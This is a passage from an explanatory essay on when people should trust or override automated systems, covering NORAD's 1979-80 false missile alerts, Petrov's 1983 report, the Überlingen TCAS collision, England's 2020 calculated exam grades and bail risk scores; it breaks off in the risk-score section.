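A 46-cent circuit caused the next alarms. To show that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The circuit, part of a device that prepared these messages, began changing some of the zeros to twos at random. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that nobody alerted any forces, but that NORAD began looking for the cause.

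At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, where the display showed nothing because its data came by a different route. SAC sent its crews to start their engines anyway, less than two minutes after the first false display. When the screen cleared, the crews shut the engines down but stayed in the aircraft. The screen then showed land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false display, missiles also appeared on the Pentagon's display, and the duty officer there called a missile display conference.

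By then the officers at all four posts were convinced that the data were false. They gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the data differed from post to post. According to Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, the officers recognised the error in two to three minutes.

The incident still lasted another half hour. The Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference so that everyone would know there was no attack. But a conference at that level also triggered precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, then took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. SAC stood down its crews 33 minutes after the first false display.

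NORAD then ran the live system in the same configuration to make the fault recur, with a new program meant to detect it. The fault recurred on 6 June, but the program did not detect it immediately. SAC's crews started their engines again and stood down after 17 minutes. GAO lists this as a fifth threat assessment conference. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum from the same day, places it below that level, which supports the senators' count of four.

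The repairs went beyond replacing the circuit. NORAD changed its line-check messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and installed a display that let it see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other posts. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the ground crews on any indication of attack. SAC changed those orders so that, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors.

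Hart and Goldwater said the alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. GAO, however, told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have launched the bombers or gone further if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment or if relations had been worse. The senators also wondered whether officers still looking for the fault would have recognised a real attack if one had followed the stray data.

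The date of one famous story about these alarms is uncertain. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200, and that Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. June looks more likely, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and came from a faulty circuit that turned zeros into twos, which could easily have produced the figure of 2,200.

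### What a second sensor adds

Officers were right to trust sensors that detected no attack over a screen full of incoming missiles, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given occasion is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one in 10,000 occasions when there is no attack.

Out of 100 million occasions, 100 are attacks. The sensor detects 99 of them and also gives about 10,000 false alarms, so when it sounds, the probability of an attack is 99 in 10,099, or about 1%. A second sensor of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, would also sound in about 98 of the 99 detected attacks, but in only about one of the 10,000 false alarms. If both sensors sound, an attack is therefore about 99% likely. If only the first sounds, the probability falls to about 0.01%.

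All of this depends on independence. If one fault can trigger both sensors, two alarms mean much less:

| Share of each sensor's false alarms with a common cause | Probability of an attack after two alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| All | 1% |

On 3 June 1980, screens in both Nebraska and the Pentagon showed missiles. The same device in Colorado sent both warnings, so one could not confirm the other. The direct line from the sensors bypassed that device and provided an independent check.

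The calculation also supports Sagan's worry about a crisis. If officers think the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, a single alarm raises it to 91%. If the second sensor detects nothing, the chance is still 9%.

### Stanislav Petrov's report, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites falsely reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes the incident alongside the American false alarms. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the centre near Moscow that received the satellites' data, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

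Petrov's job was to assess the signal and report his judgment. He could not order a launch, and the decision on how to respond belonged to the political leadership. When he rejected the computer's output, he made a corrective override of a warning only, though people often describe him as the man who decided not to start a nuclear war. Inter Press Service reports that he refused to pass on the alert, but by his own account he telephoned his superiors.

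Yuri Votintsev, the general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, also described the false alarm in the 1990s, but the reasons for the judgement come from Petrov's own later interviews. Petrov said that nobody would start a war with only five missiles and that he distrusted a satellite system which had entered service too soon. He also said he was far from certain and put the odds at about even. Investigators later blamed the alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

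Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported a real attack. Relations were very tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to launch would have needed confirmation from other systems, including ground radars. That is plausible, though the mission had an interest in saying so. Petrov made his judgement before the radars could have detected an approaching missile, so he was relying mainly on how strange the attack looked. He was right, but one correct guess at even odds is weak evidence that an officer in his place would usually be right.

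### Is there time to check?

A missile from Soviet territory would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine would have taken less. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" during the alarm of 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile off Oregon. In a more recent timeline by Global Zero (2020), which campaigns against nuclear weapons, warning teams must state their initial confidence in the warning within four minutes of launch. If their confidence is medium or high, the President hears of the warning within the next five minutes.

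On that schedule, the final judgement of November 1979 would have come too late for the first report. But the quickest and most useful check took the officers only about a minute. They saw that the satellites and radars showed nothing, which was enough to justify reporting no confidence.

The objection is stronger for a submarine attack on the leadership and the command posts. Hart and Goldwater accepted that such an attack could destroy much of the warning system early on. A president who spent the first few minutes waiting for certainty might then lose some of the means to respond.

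The harm a delay could do depends partly on policy. A country whose forces can survive a first strike has less need to fire before the missiles land. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer and critic of American nuclear policy, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when planners adopted the option of launching while an attack was still under way. Before that, they had relied more on confirming the attack first. The Institute for Defense Analyses suggests gaining time through better sensors and earlier preparation. Rehearsal may also help. The National Security Archive describes how, in October 1977, Carter's staff invited him to take part in a simulated missile attack conference.

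The American procedure also gained time by separating precautions from the decision to attack. Brown explained that SAC had once kept armed bombers in the air. Now that they waited on the ground, their crews had to get ready on any warning, however doubtful. Starting an engine takes little effort and is easy to undo, so SAC could start the engines in two minutes without settling whether the attack was real. If the crews had waited for proof, everyone would have been under more pressure to reach a conclusion quickly.

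But an adversary can detect precautions taken during a false alarm. After the November alarm the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". In June 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own. An unnamed American defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

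### Promises of human control

In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that relied less on human judgement. According to the National Security Archive, if the system lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could start a semi-automatic retaliatory strike. Perimeter was meant to make retaliation possible even if an American attack had killed the people entitled to order it.

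Advances in AI have since prompted governments to commit to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

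The American commitment is broader, because the word "informing" covers the warning system. A commitment that covered only the decision would allow software to combine satellite and radar data into a single estimate of the chance of attack, as long as a president made the final choice. The president would formally be in control, but could be looking at a false warning like the one on SAC's screen on 3 June. Neither commitment requires that officers be able to see the raw data from each sensor separately, which is how they caught the errors of 1979 and 1980.

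## The Überlingen mid-air collision, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft carried a working device that gave the pilots an escape manoeuvre 36 seconds before impact. The pilots had less time than the officers who caught the false missile warnings, who had a few minutes to compare one set of sensors with another. The cargo crew followed the instruction from their device, but the airliner's crew did the opposite of theirs because an air traffic controller had just told them to.

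*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's federal bureau of aircraft accident investigation (BFU), reconstructs the flights from cockpit recorders, radar and radio recordings, and the memory of the airliner's collision-avoidance computer.

### How TCAS works

The device was TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which needs no equipment on the ground. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, whose replies include their altitude. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. The computer uses changes in these figures to calculate how fast the aircraft are converging, and every second it recalculates the time left until they are closest.

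Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when the estimated time to closest approach falls below 48 seconds. A voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre, but should not do so yet. If the aircraft are still going to pass too close when the time falls below 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilot should begin to respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, a later advisory can require 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction.

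At Überlingen the two aircraft were at the same altitude and closing at about 710 knots. They were 9.94 nautical miles apart when the traffic advisories sounded and 7.11 nautical miles apart when the resolution advisories did. At that speed they would close those distances in 50 and 36 seconds, so both warnings came very close to their time thresholds.

### The last 50 seconds

Five men sat in the cockpit of the airliner, a Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona. The commander, in the left seat, was flying the aircraft and qualifying for the approach to Barcelona. An instructor, the airline's chief pilot, sat on his right and handled the radio. The others were a navigator, a flight engineer and a copilot, who sat behind the commander and had no duties on this flight. The crew noticed the cargo jet, a Boeing 757, on the TCAS display more than two minutes before the collision, and worked out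 that it was at their altitude.

| Seconds before impact | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller orders a quick descent to 35,000 feet; before he finishes, the instructor says "descend" | |
| 36 | The commander pushes the nose down as TCAS sounds "climb, climb" | TCAS sounds "descend, descend"; the captain starts down about two seconds later |
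| 33 | Copilot: "It says climb." Instructor: "He is guiding us down." Copilot: "Descend?" | |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order | |
| 22 | | "Increase descent" |
| 19 | The controller reports traffic on the right, but it is on the left | |
| 13 | | The crew radio that they are making a TCAS descent; the controller does not hear |
| 8 | "Increase climb"; the copilot again objects that it says climb | |

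Nobody answered the copilot's question. BFU concluded that the controller's second order ended the discussion and reinforced the pilots' decision. The controller repeated the order only because the crew had not acknowledged the first one, which BFU attributed to their disagreement.

The second order should have carried little weight as evidence. It came from the same controller, looking at the same radar, and he didn't know that TCAS had issued any advisories because no link sent them to the ground. He added that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, which made a descent look safe, but the Boeing had already left that height.

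The commander may have had doubts. Six seconds after the climb advisory, he pulled the control column back, and the descent briefly stopped steepening. The BFU thinks he was only adjusting the rate of descent, but accepts that he may have been reacting to TCAS or the copilot. A few seconds later, he pushed the column forward again.

The controller's plan would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it, although he gave the order too late to maintain the required separation. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by impact, so the Boeing would have passed above it by staying level. The TCAS plan would also have worked if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS, and neither crew could tell what the other had heard.

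### The manuals, the cockpit and the control room

The Tupolev's flight manual described crew lookout and the correct execution of controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. One table listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation, while another page prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. Together, these passages allowed a crew to decline to climb but not to descend, which would have been hard to work out in a few seconds at night. Levelling off would have been enough to avoid the collision, because the Boeing also descended about 1,100 feet and would have passed beneath the Tupolev.

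The TCAS manufacturer's guide had a similar flaw. It called the system a backup to air traffic control but also required pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's clearance. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the American aviation regulator (FAA), traces some of the confusion to the word "backup", which can mean either an aid that ranks below the main system or the last resort once the main system has failed. Some airlines took the first meaning and trained crews to get the controller's agreement before following an advisory. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on an FAA circular that told pilots to respond immediately. According to the investigators, each crew followed its training.

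The Tupolev's two pilots had never experienced a real resolution advisory, and their airline had no simulator with TCAS. It was also unclear who was in command. The airline listed the man in the left seat as commander, while the Russian aviation ministry listed the instructor. The BFU considered the instructor to be in command. The copilot, apparently the only one who understood what the advisory meant, had no official function.

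One controller in Zurich, which controlled that stretch of German airspace, was doing several people's jobs. His colleague had gone to rest about 20 minutes earlier, under an unofficial arrangement that managers had tolerated for years. To handle a delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen, he had to move between two radar screens ten feet apart, each with its own radio frequency. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system, and the backup telephone did not work either. An audible alert went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

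Controllers in Karlsruhe, who had a working alert, saw the conflict about two minutes before the impact and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. They did not try the international emergency frequency because the rules required them to coordinate first with the Zurich controller, whom they could not reach. Like the men on the Sides in 1988, they had assessed the situation correctly but could not pass on their assessment.

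Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, gave more weight to the maintenance. He argued that the BFU offered little guidance on assessing the risks of such work beforehand, and that the Swiss air traffic organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier near misses. Skyguide, which ran the Zurich centre, accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

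### The argument for obeying at once

The investigators, as quoted by the FAA, concluded that a resolution advisory has the highest priority because TCAS issues one only when other means of separation have failed or are wrong. A crew that stops to consult the controller or other instruments may use up the time it needs to avoid a collision.

The separation lost to discussion is easy to estimate. A vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second. A pilot in level flight who reacts after five seconds, and takes about three more to reach that speed, will have moved roughly 710 feet when the 35 seconds are up. Ten seconds of discussion would reduce that by 250 feet, a serious loss that would still leave a gap if the other crew obeyed. In the Tupolev the exchange lasted only about four seconds, and the crew were already descending when it began. Descending did far more harm than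 the delay. The accident is therefore better evidence for obeying an advisory than for obeying it instantly, and a longer discussion might even have let the copilot persuade the others to obey.

But the crew had almost nothing useful to discuss. They could see the Boeing's lights, but the BFU found that nobody could judge its height or path by eye on a dark night. The controller had less information than TCAS. No available check was likely to improve on the advisory, so obeying it immediately would not have been premature closure.

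This is a strong case against deliberating at the moment of action, but it depends on features that many automated systems lack. TCAS only determines whether an aircraft should climb or descend in the next half minute, using measured distances and altitudes. It does not have to judge the intentions of the people in the other aircraft, as the crew of the Vincennes did. The units in the two aircraft also coordinate, so a pilot who trusts his own judgement can ruin the other crew's escape even if his plan would have worked by itself. Engineers also had years of experience with the logic. American airliners had carried TCAS since the early 1990s, European and Japanese authorities had run their own evaluations, and a 1993 version reduced needless alerts at low altitude. By contrast, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a system whose criteria were too broad.

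Even TCAS guidance left some room for judgement. The FAA circular allowed a crew to depart from an advisory if following it would endanger the flight, or if they had definitely seen the other aircraft and could stay clear of it. German guidance had a similar exception, but added that a crew who declined an advisory must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, because the system might be coordinating with another aircraft without their knowledge. Such a limit is sensible when the person deciding can see only part of the plan.

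### Settling the argument beforehand

How pilots should respond to an advisory has to be debated on the ground so that they don't debate it in flight. That debate had gone on for decades before the collision. A 1978 FAA document called a forerunner of TCAS a backup that must not interfere with air traffic control. At a 1992 congressional hearing, the American pilots' union asked for a last-resort system that pilots would obey "in a mandatory sense", but the official documents kept less binding wording.

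On 31 January 2001, two aircraft nearly collided over Japan after a Tokyo controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. As the 747 began descending, its TCAS issued a climb advisory, but the crew kept descending. The other aircraft, a DC-10, was descending on its own TCAS advisory. The crews could see each other and swerved in time, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation rules, stress the need to obey TCAS advisories. They had been preparing their recommendations for months but did not issue them until a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

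ICAO adopted clearer rules in March 2003, and they took effect that November, almost three years after the near miss. Moving the debate out of the cockpit gives people time to think, but crews have to work under a bad rule until the debate ends. Pilots must now follow resolution advisories immediately, even if they contradict air traffic control, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) from FOCA, the Swiss civil aviation office.

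The software changed as well. Version 7.1, published in June 2008, can reverse its advisories in more of the situations where both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. If one crew disobeys its advisory, the system can then direct the other crew in the opposite direction. Engineers also replaced the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because pilots had sometimes responded to the old wording by going the wrong way.

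Pilots still often fail to comply fully with TCAS advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), written for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, covers 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They come from a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace, spanning more than nine million flight hours. Measured against fixed thresholds for vertical speed, pilots had followed 37.9% of the advisories after eight seconds and 55.1% after twelve. A second method, which allowed for reaction time and for how fast an aircraft can change its vertical speed, put compliance at 55.0% and 53.7%. Roughly another 30% of pilots responded in the right direction but too weakly.

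Compliance was worse for "climb" and "descend", the advisories at Überlingen, and never exceeded 33% under either method. Opposite responses were much rarer, at around 5% under the second method. A short article by the same researchers, Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's going on up there?*, reports that pilots flew 58% of all advisories in the opposite direction or did not follow them. This figure should be treated with caution because, according to the full study, the first method may count too many responses as opposite.

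The radar data can't show why pilots' responses were inadequate. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft, and some may have been too gentle with the controls. Correct responses did increase the vertical distance between aircraft, but cases in which a poor response badly reduced it were too few for firm statistical conclusions. The coordination argument also applies less often than Überlingen suggests, because both aircraft received an advisory in only 172 of the 1,084 encounters. In the rest, the case for obeying the advisory depends more on the quality of the system's logic. Still, a clear rule has not been enough to produce prompt and correct responses. The airlines' trade association, IATA, planned to add the study's second measure to its safety dashboard in 2025, which would let airlines review their crews' responses after the event.

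### When a car asks a person

In the Tupolev, a machine advised and people decided. Some driverless taxis reverse these roles. When a Waymo car's software cannot interpret a scene, it can send a question to a remote employee, whose role is formally only advisory. The employee answers or suggests a path but does not steer, and the software decides whether to use the answer.

In practice, whether the software can reject an employee's answer depends on whether it has anything to check the answer against. If an employee suggests a path and the car's sensors detect a wall across it, the car can reject the suggestion. If the software needs to know whether a police officer is waving the car through, it probably requested help because its own reading was inconclusive, and the employee's answer may decide what the car does. But unlike an aircraft 36 seconds from a collision, a car stopped in a safe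 place can usually wait while a second person looks at the same pictures.

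## England's calculated exam grades, 2020

In August 2020 the British government abandoned the grades that a statistical model had given England's school-leavers, four days after the pupils received them. Unlike the crews at Überlingen, who had seconds to decide, officials had almost five months between cancelling the exams and publishing the grades. During that time several people told them which pupils would lose out.

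The exams were GCSEs, which pupils usually take at 16, and A levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and universities use to select students. The government cancelled both on 18 March 2020, as it closed schools to most pupils during the pandemic. Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, then designed a way for exam boards to calculate grades instead.

### How the model worked

Teachers estimated the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject and ranked the pupils, as Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research had found that people are better at comparing pupils than at judging them against an absolute standard. Teachers also tend to be generous in their estimates, and almost all those interviewed told Ofqual that they had predicted how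 pupils would do on a good day.

The model used a school's past results in a subject to predict how many of each grade the school would get. It raised or lowered that prediction if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. The boards then assigned the predicted grades to pupils in rank order, highest first.

In an invented example, a school enters 20 pupils for A-level maths, and nobody there has ever got an A or A*. This year's pupils did slightly better in their GCSEs than earlier pupils, which moves 5% of the predicted grades from D to B.

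| Grade | Past results | Adjustment | Prediction | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* or A | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| B | 10% | +5 | 15% | 3 |
| C | 40% | 0 | 40% | 8 |
| D | 30% | −5 | 25% | 5 |
| E | 20% | 0 | 20% | 4 |

The teachers rank one pupil first and estimate her grade as an A*. She gets a B, like the pupils ranked second and third, because the model predicted no grade above a B for the school. Her GCSE results make up only one-twentieth of the group's average, and the teachers' estimate has no effect. Halfon (2020), the MP who chaired the House of Commons Education Committee, raised the case of a school that had never received a result above a C.

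A handful of past results cannot support a reliable prediction, so the model gave more weight to teachers' estimates in groups of fewer than 15, counting both current and past entries. In the smallest groups, pupils received their teachers' estimates unchanged. If the pupil's school had only ever entered three or four people for maths, she would have kept her A*. Independent schools gained from this exception because they had more small groups.

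Ofqual had tested the method on the 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it predicted more than 90% of pupils' grades to within one grade. An error of one grade can still change whether a university accepts a pupil.

### Who could decide

Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, could direct Ofqual to take government policy into account, but Ofqual was independent of ministers and answered to Parliament. *Corporate statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (Oldroyd, 2025) sets out this division of powers for the public inquiry into the pandemic. According to Robert Halfon's website, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told the Education Committee that Ofqual had the final say over the algorithm.

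Williamson's instructions settled much of what the algorithm would do. On 31 March he directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades close to that of previous years, as far as possible. Teachers' estimates were far higher, so Ofqual could meet that aim only by lowering many of them. He also asked for an appeals process that checked whether the boards had used the right data and applied the method correctly, without reopening teachers' judgements of individual pupils.

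FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco* reports that Taylor later told MPs Ofqual had recommended socially distanced exams first, delayed exams second and some form of calculated grade third. He suggested that the third option should have been a kind of teacher's certificate that did not imitate exam grades. Officials at the education department had also advised going ahead with exams. On 16 March they warned that moderating teachers' estimates would probably lower them and "may lead to a high level of challenge".

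Two days later the government cancelled the exams. Oldroyd places the decision between 11:48 a.m. and 2:35 p.m., and her department could find no document explaining how ministers reached it. Ministers had good reasons to hurry, because schools were about to close and the exams would have started within two months. But the decision left Ofqual with its third preference and a target that made the result hard to defend.

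### Warnings before results day

A week after the reversal, Helen MacNamara, a senior official at the Cabinet Office, reconstructed the months before it in *Exam results 2020* (MacNamara, 2020). She wrote that respondents to Ofqual's spring consultation had already pointed out that the model would penalise improving schools and "outliers", meaning strong pupils in weak schools. Ofqual concluded that it could not correct this without being unfair to someone else.

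Jon Coles, head of a large group of schools and a former senior official in the education department, wrote to the department in June and to Williamson in July. He agreed that teachers' estimates needed moderating but objected that the model did not use them at all for large groups of students, even though a school's results vary too much from year to year to predict accurately. After meeting Coles on 15 July, Williamson raised the problem with Ofqual, which said it could not make the model more flexible. Coles later testified that Williamson had told him he might be right but that it was too late. Williamson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he did not remember saying so.

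On 31 July Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment, which runs one of the exam boards, told the department that his team had identified between 400 and 4,000 outliers, depending on the version of the model. He suggested giving their names to universities so that admissions staff could treat them more sensitively. The department passed this to Ofqual, and they left the problem to the appeals process. MacNamara called that the wrong decision.

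Few outsiders could test the model, because Ofqual did not publish its details until results day. In its July report, *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020), the Education Committee had asked for immediate publication. MacNamara added that the education department had not tested the algorithm's technical side either and may not have understood it.

### August 2020

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 August | Scotland publishes results that its own exam authority has moderated |
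| 7 August | Ofqual warns the Prime Minister's office about outliers |
| 11 August | After protests, Scotland restores teachers' estimates |
| 12 August | Williamson's department promises that pupils in England can appeal using mock exam results |
| 13 August | Pupils in England receive their A-level results |
| 15 August | Ofqual publishes rules for mock-exam appeals and withdraws them within hours |
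| 17 August | The government and Ofqual return to teachers' estimates |

Scotland reversed course six days before England did, which gave England a warning. Schools Week's *Civil service boss Covid exams U-turn most awful governing ever* reports that Simon Case, then the most senior official in the Prime Minister's office, told the Covid inquiry it was "very frustrating" to see the same thing happen again.

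The promise about mock exams was an attempt to save the model by offering students an alternative to its grades. Schools set mocks at different times and mark them to different standards. According to the Education Committee's chair, Ofqual had told Williamson that it could not be confident of getting trustworthy grades from them. Ofqual nevertheless wrote the rules. Tes' *Ofqual* (2020) reports that Ofqual told MPs Williamson had demanded that it withdraw them four hours after his office agreed to them.

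Neither Ofqual nor the government could easily settle the matter alone. Ofqual held the formal power over the grades, but the government had set the original target and had to give it up before the outcome could change. Williamson testified that he spent about 72 hours in "desperate negotiations", at times waiting six hours for Ofqual's board to finish a meeting. He thought the whole board might have resigned if he had ordered it to use teachers' grades.

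On results day, 40% of A-level grades were lower than schools had estimated, according to BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*. England awards about 719,000 A levels, so the model lowered nearly 290,000 grades. Ofqual said that 96.4% of grades either matched the school's estimate or differed from it by one grade. The other 3.6%, roughly 26,000 grades, differed by more than one grade.

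A and A* grades made up about 25% of A-level results in 2019, about 28% under the model and about 38% after the reversal. A* grades alone made up 7.7% in 2019 and 13.9% on teachers' estimates. The final A* share could not have been lower than 13.9%, because pupils received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) notes.

The four-day gap caused trouble for universities, which confirm places on results day. Some applicants who lost a place on Thursday met the conditions of their offer on Monday, but by then the university might have given the place to someone else. The government lifted its limit on student numbers, but it could not add laboratories or hospital placements in a month. Some students had to wait until 2021 for a place, which left fewer places for that year's applicants. If officials had shared the outliers' names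 with universities on 31 July, as Oates suggested, admissions staff could have held places for them.

### Was the reversal the only fair remedy left?

The case for the reversal is that there was no workable way to correct grades one at a time. The pupil in the example had no good grounds for an ordinary appeal, because her school's past results were accurate and the board had applied the formula correctly. The process had worked as Ofqual intended. She could sit an exam in the autumn, but only after her course had begun. An appeal based on her mock exam would have depended on how her school happened to run its mocks. Halfon described the narrow appeals process as one for "the well-heeled and sharp-elbowed", since it favoured families who knew how to press their case.

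Critics of the reversal can answer that it replaced one blanket rule with another. Some schools whose grades had previously ranged from A* to E submitted only A*s and As, according to an Ofqual analysis that Oldroyd quotes. The reversal accepted those estimates in full. It lowered nobody's grades, but pupils whose teachers had estimated strictly now had to compete for university places with pupils whose teachers had been more generous, and could lose places as a result. Ofqual had built the model largely to prevent this kind of unfairness between schools.

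The reversal was a corrective override for pupils whose teachers had judged them accurately and a harmful one for pupils whose lower calculated grade had been right. Nobody sat the exams, so it is impossible to know which group was larger.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) gives some support to both arguments, though the regulator declined to say whether any exam body had performed well or badly. All four UK nations used some version of calculated grades and had to reissue them, which suggests that the problem went beyond Ofqual's formula. Taylor told MPs that the "fundamental mistake" was to believe that the public would ever accept such a system, and Williamson now says much the same about any moderation of teachers' grades. Both men have an interest in this view, because the faults of Ofqual's model matter less if no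 model could have worked.

But the Office for Statistics Regulation also criticised how little the exam bodies had checked individual results before publication. They mostly examined averages and expected appeals to catch the remaining problems. The Office concluded that public concern about pupils whose grades fell far below their teachers' estimates was predictable, and that checking such cases should have been part of quality assurance.

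This makes 31 July look like a clearer case of premature closure than 17 August. Even if Oates's highest figure was right and each case took an hour, 100 people could have reviewed all 4,000 cases in a working week. Results day was nearly two weeks away, and MacNamara noted that officials could have moved it. By 17 August, universities were filling their courses, and reviewing every lowered grade at that rate would have taken the same 100 people more than a year. Giving everyone the higher grade was probably the least bad choice by then, largely because officials had not taken better options earlier.

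Earlier corrections might not have saved the model. Raising the grades of 4,000 outliers would have left the vast majority of the lowered grades unchanged, and pupils in improving schools would still have had a grievance. Reviewers would also have lacked good evidence, because reforms since 2015 had moved most A-level assessment into final exams, leaving many pupils with little coursework that an outsider could mark. Individual reviews can also leave a bad rule in place, as tribunal reviews did in Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme, whereas the reversal at least removed the rule for everyone.

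### Planning for cancelled exams

Before the pandemic, neither Ofqual nor the education department had a plan for cancelling a whole season of exams. Their plans covered floods, leaked papers and sick pupils. Even after August 2020, they were slow to make one. FE News reports that people interviewed for a study of the pandemic response thought the worst part of the response was the failure to make contingency plans that summer and autumn.

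The government cancelled exams again in January 2021. Williamson promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms", and this time teachers could base their grades on evidence they had collected. He has since said that this worked very well, although the share of top grades rose further. Before exams returned in 2022, the government published a fallback plan under which teachers would again assess their own pupils if exams could not go ahead.

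According to Williamson, the government now asks all schools to collect evidence of pupils' work during the course. This should help with the problem that made the appeals process fail in 2020, because a reviewer could look at more than a teacher's estimate and the school's history. A future government would still need some way to compare schools, because the evidence does not ensure that an A at one school means the same as an A at another.

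There is less agreement about who should be in charge next time. Williamson told the inquiry that in an emergency the education department should take direct control instead of negotiating with a regulator's board. The Office for Statistics Regulation recommended clarifying the separate roles of the minister who commissions a model and the officials who build it, and having them regularly review whether it will do what the minister wants. Direct control might have sped up the reversal in August. A review in June or July could have made ministers face the consequences of their target while they could still change it.

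## Judges and child-welfare staff who overrule risk scores

A risk score estimates, largely from a person's record, how likely that person is to miss a court date, for example, or to be arrested again. Unlike England's ministers, who overrode a model once for a whole year group, American judges and child-protection workers override risk scores one person at a time, thousands of times a year. Researchers can therefore compare many judges and workers who faced similar cases.

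### How a score reaches a judge

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes how this worked in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Both came from a points system based on factors such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. The tool recommended detention for defendants who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, usually with regular check-ins.

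The report also contained facts that the points system ignored, such as a detailed description of the charges and whether the defendant had a home or a telephone. The officer who prepared the report could recommend departing from the tool's advice if a supervisor agreed. Officers did this in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention.

The judge could ignore both the tool and the officer. Judges overrode the tool by releasing the defendant in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention and by detaining the defendant in 12% of the cases where it recommended release. (Angelova and colleagues counted defendants who could not pay their bail as detained.) Judges generally decided from the report alone, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. Most of what they knew beyond the score therefore came from the same short report that contained it.

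### The outcomes nobody sees

Courts learn whether a released defendant stays out of trouble, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they can't tell which detentions were mistakes.

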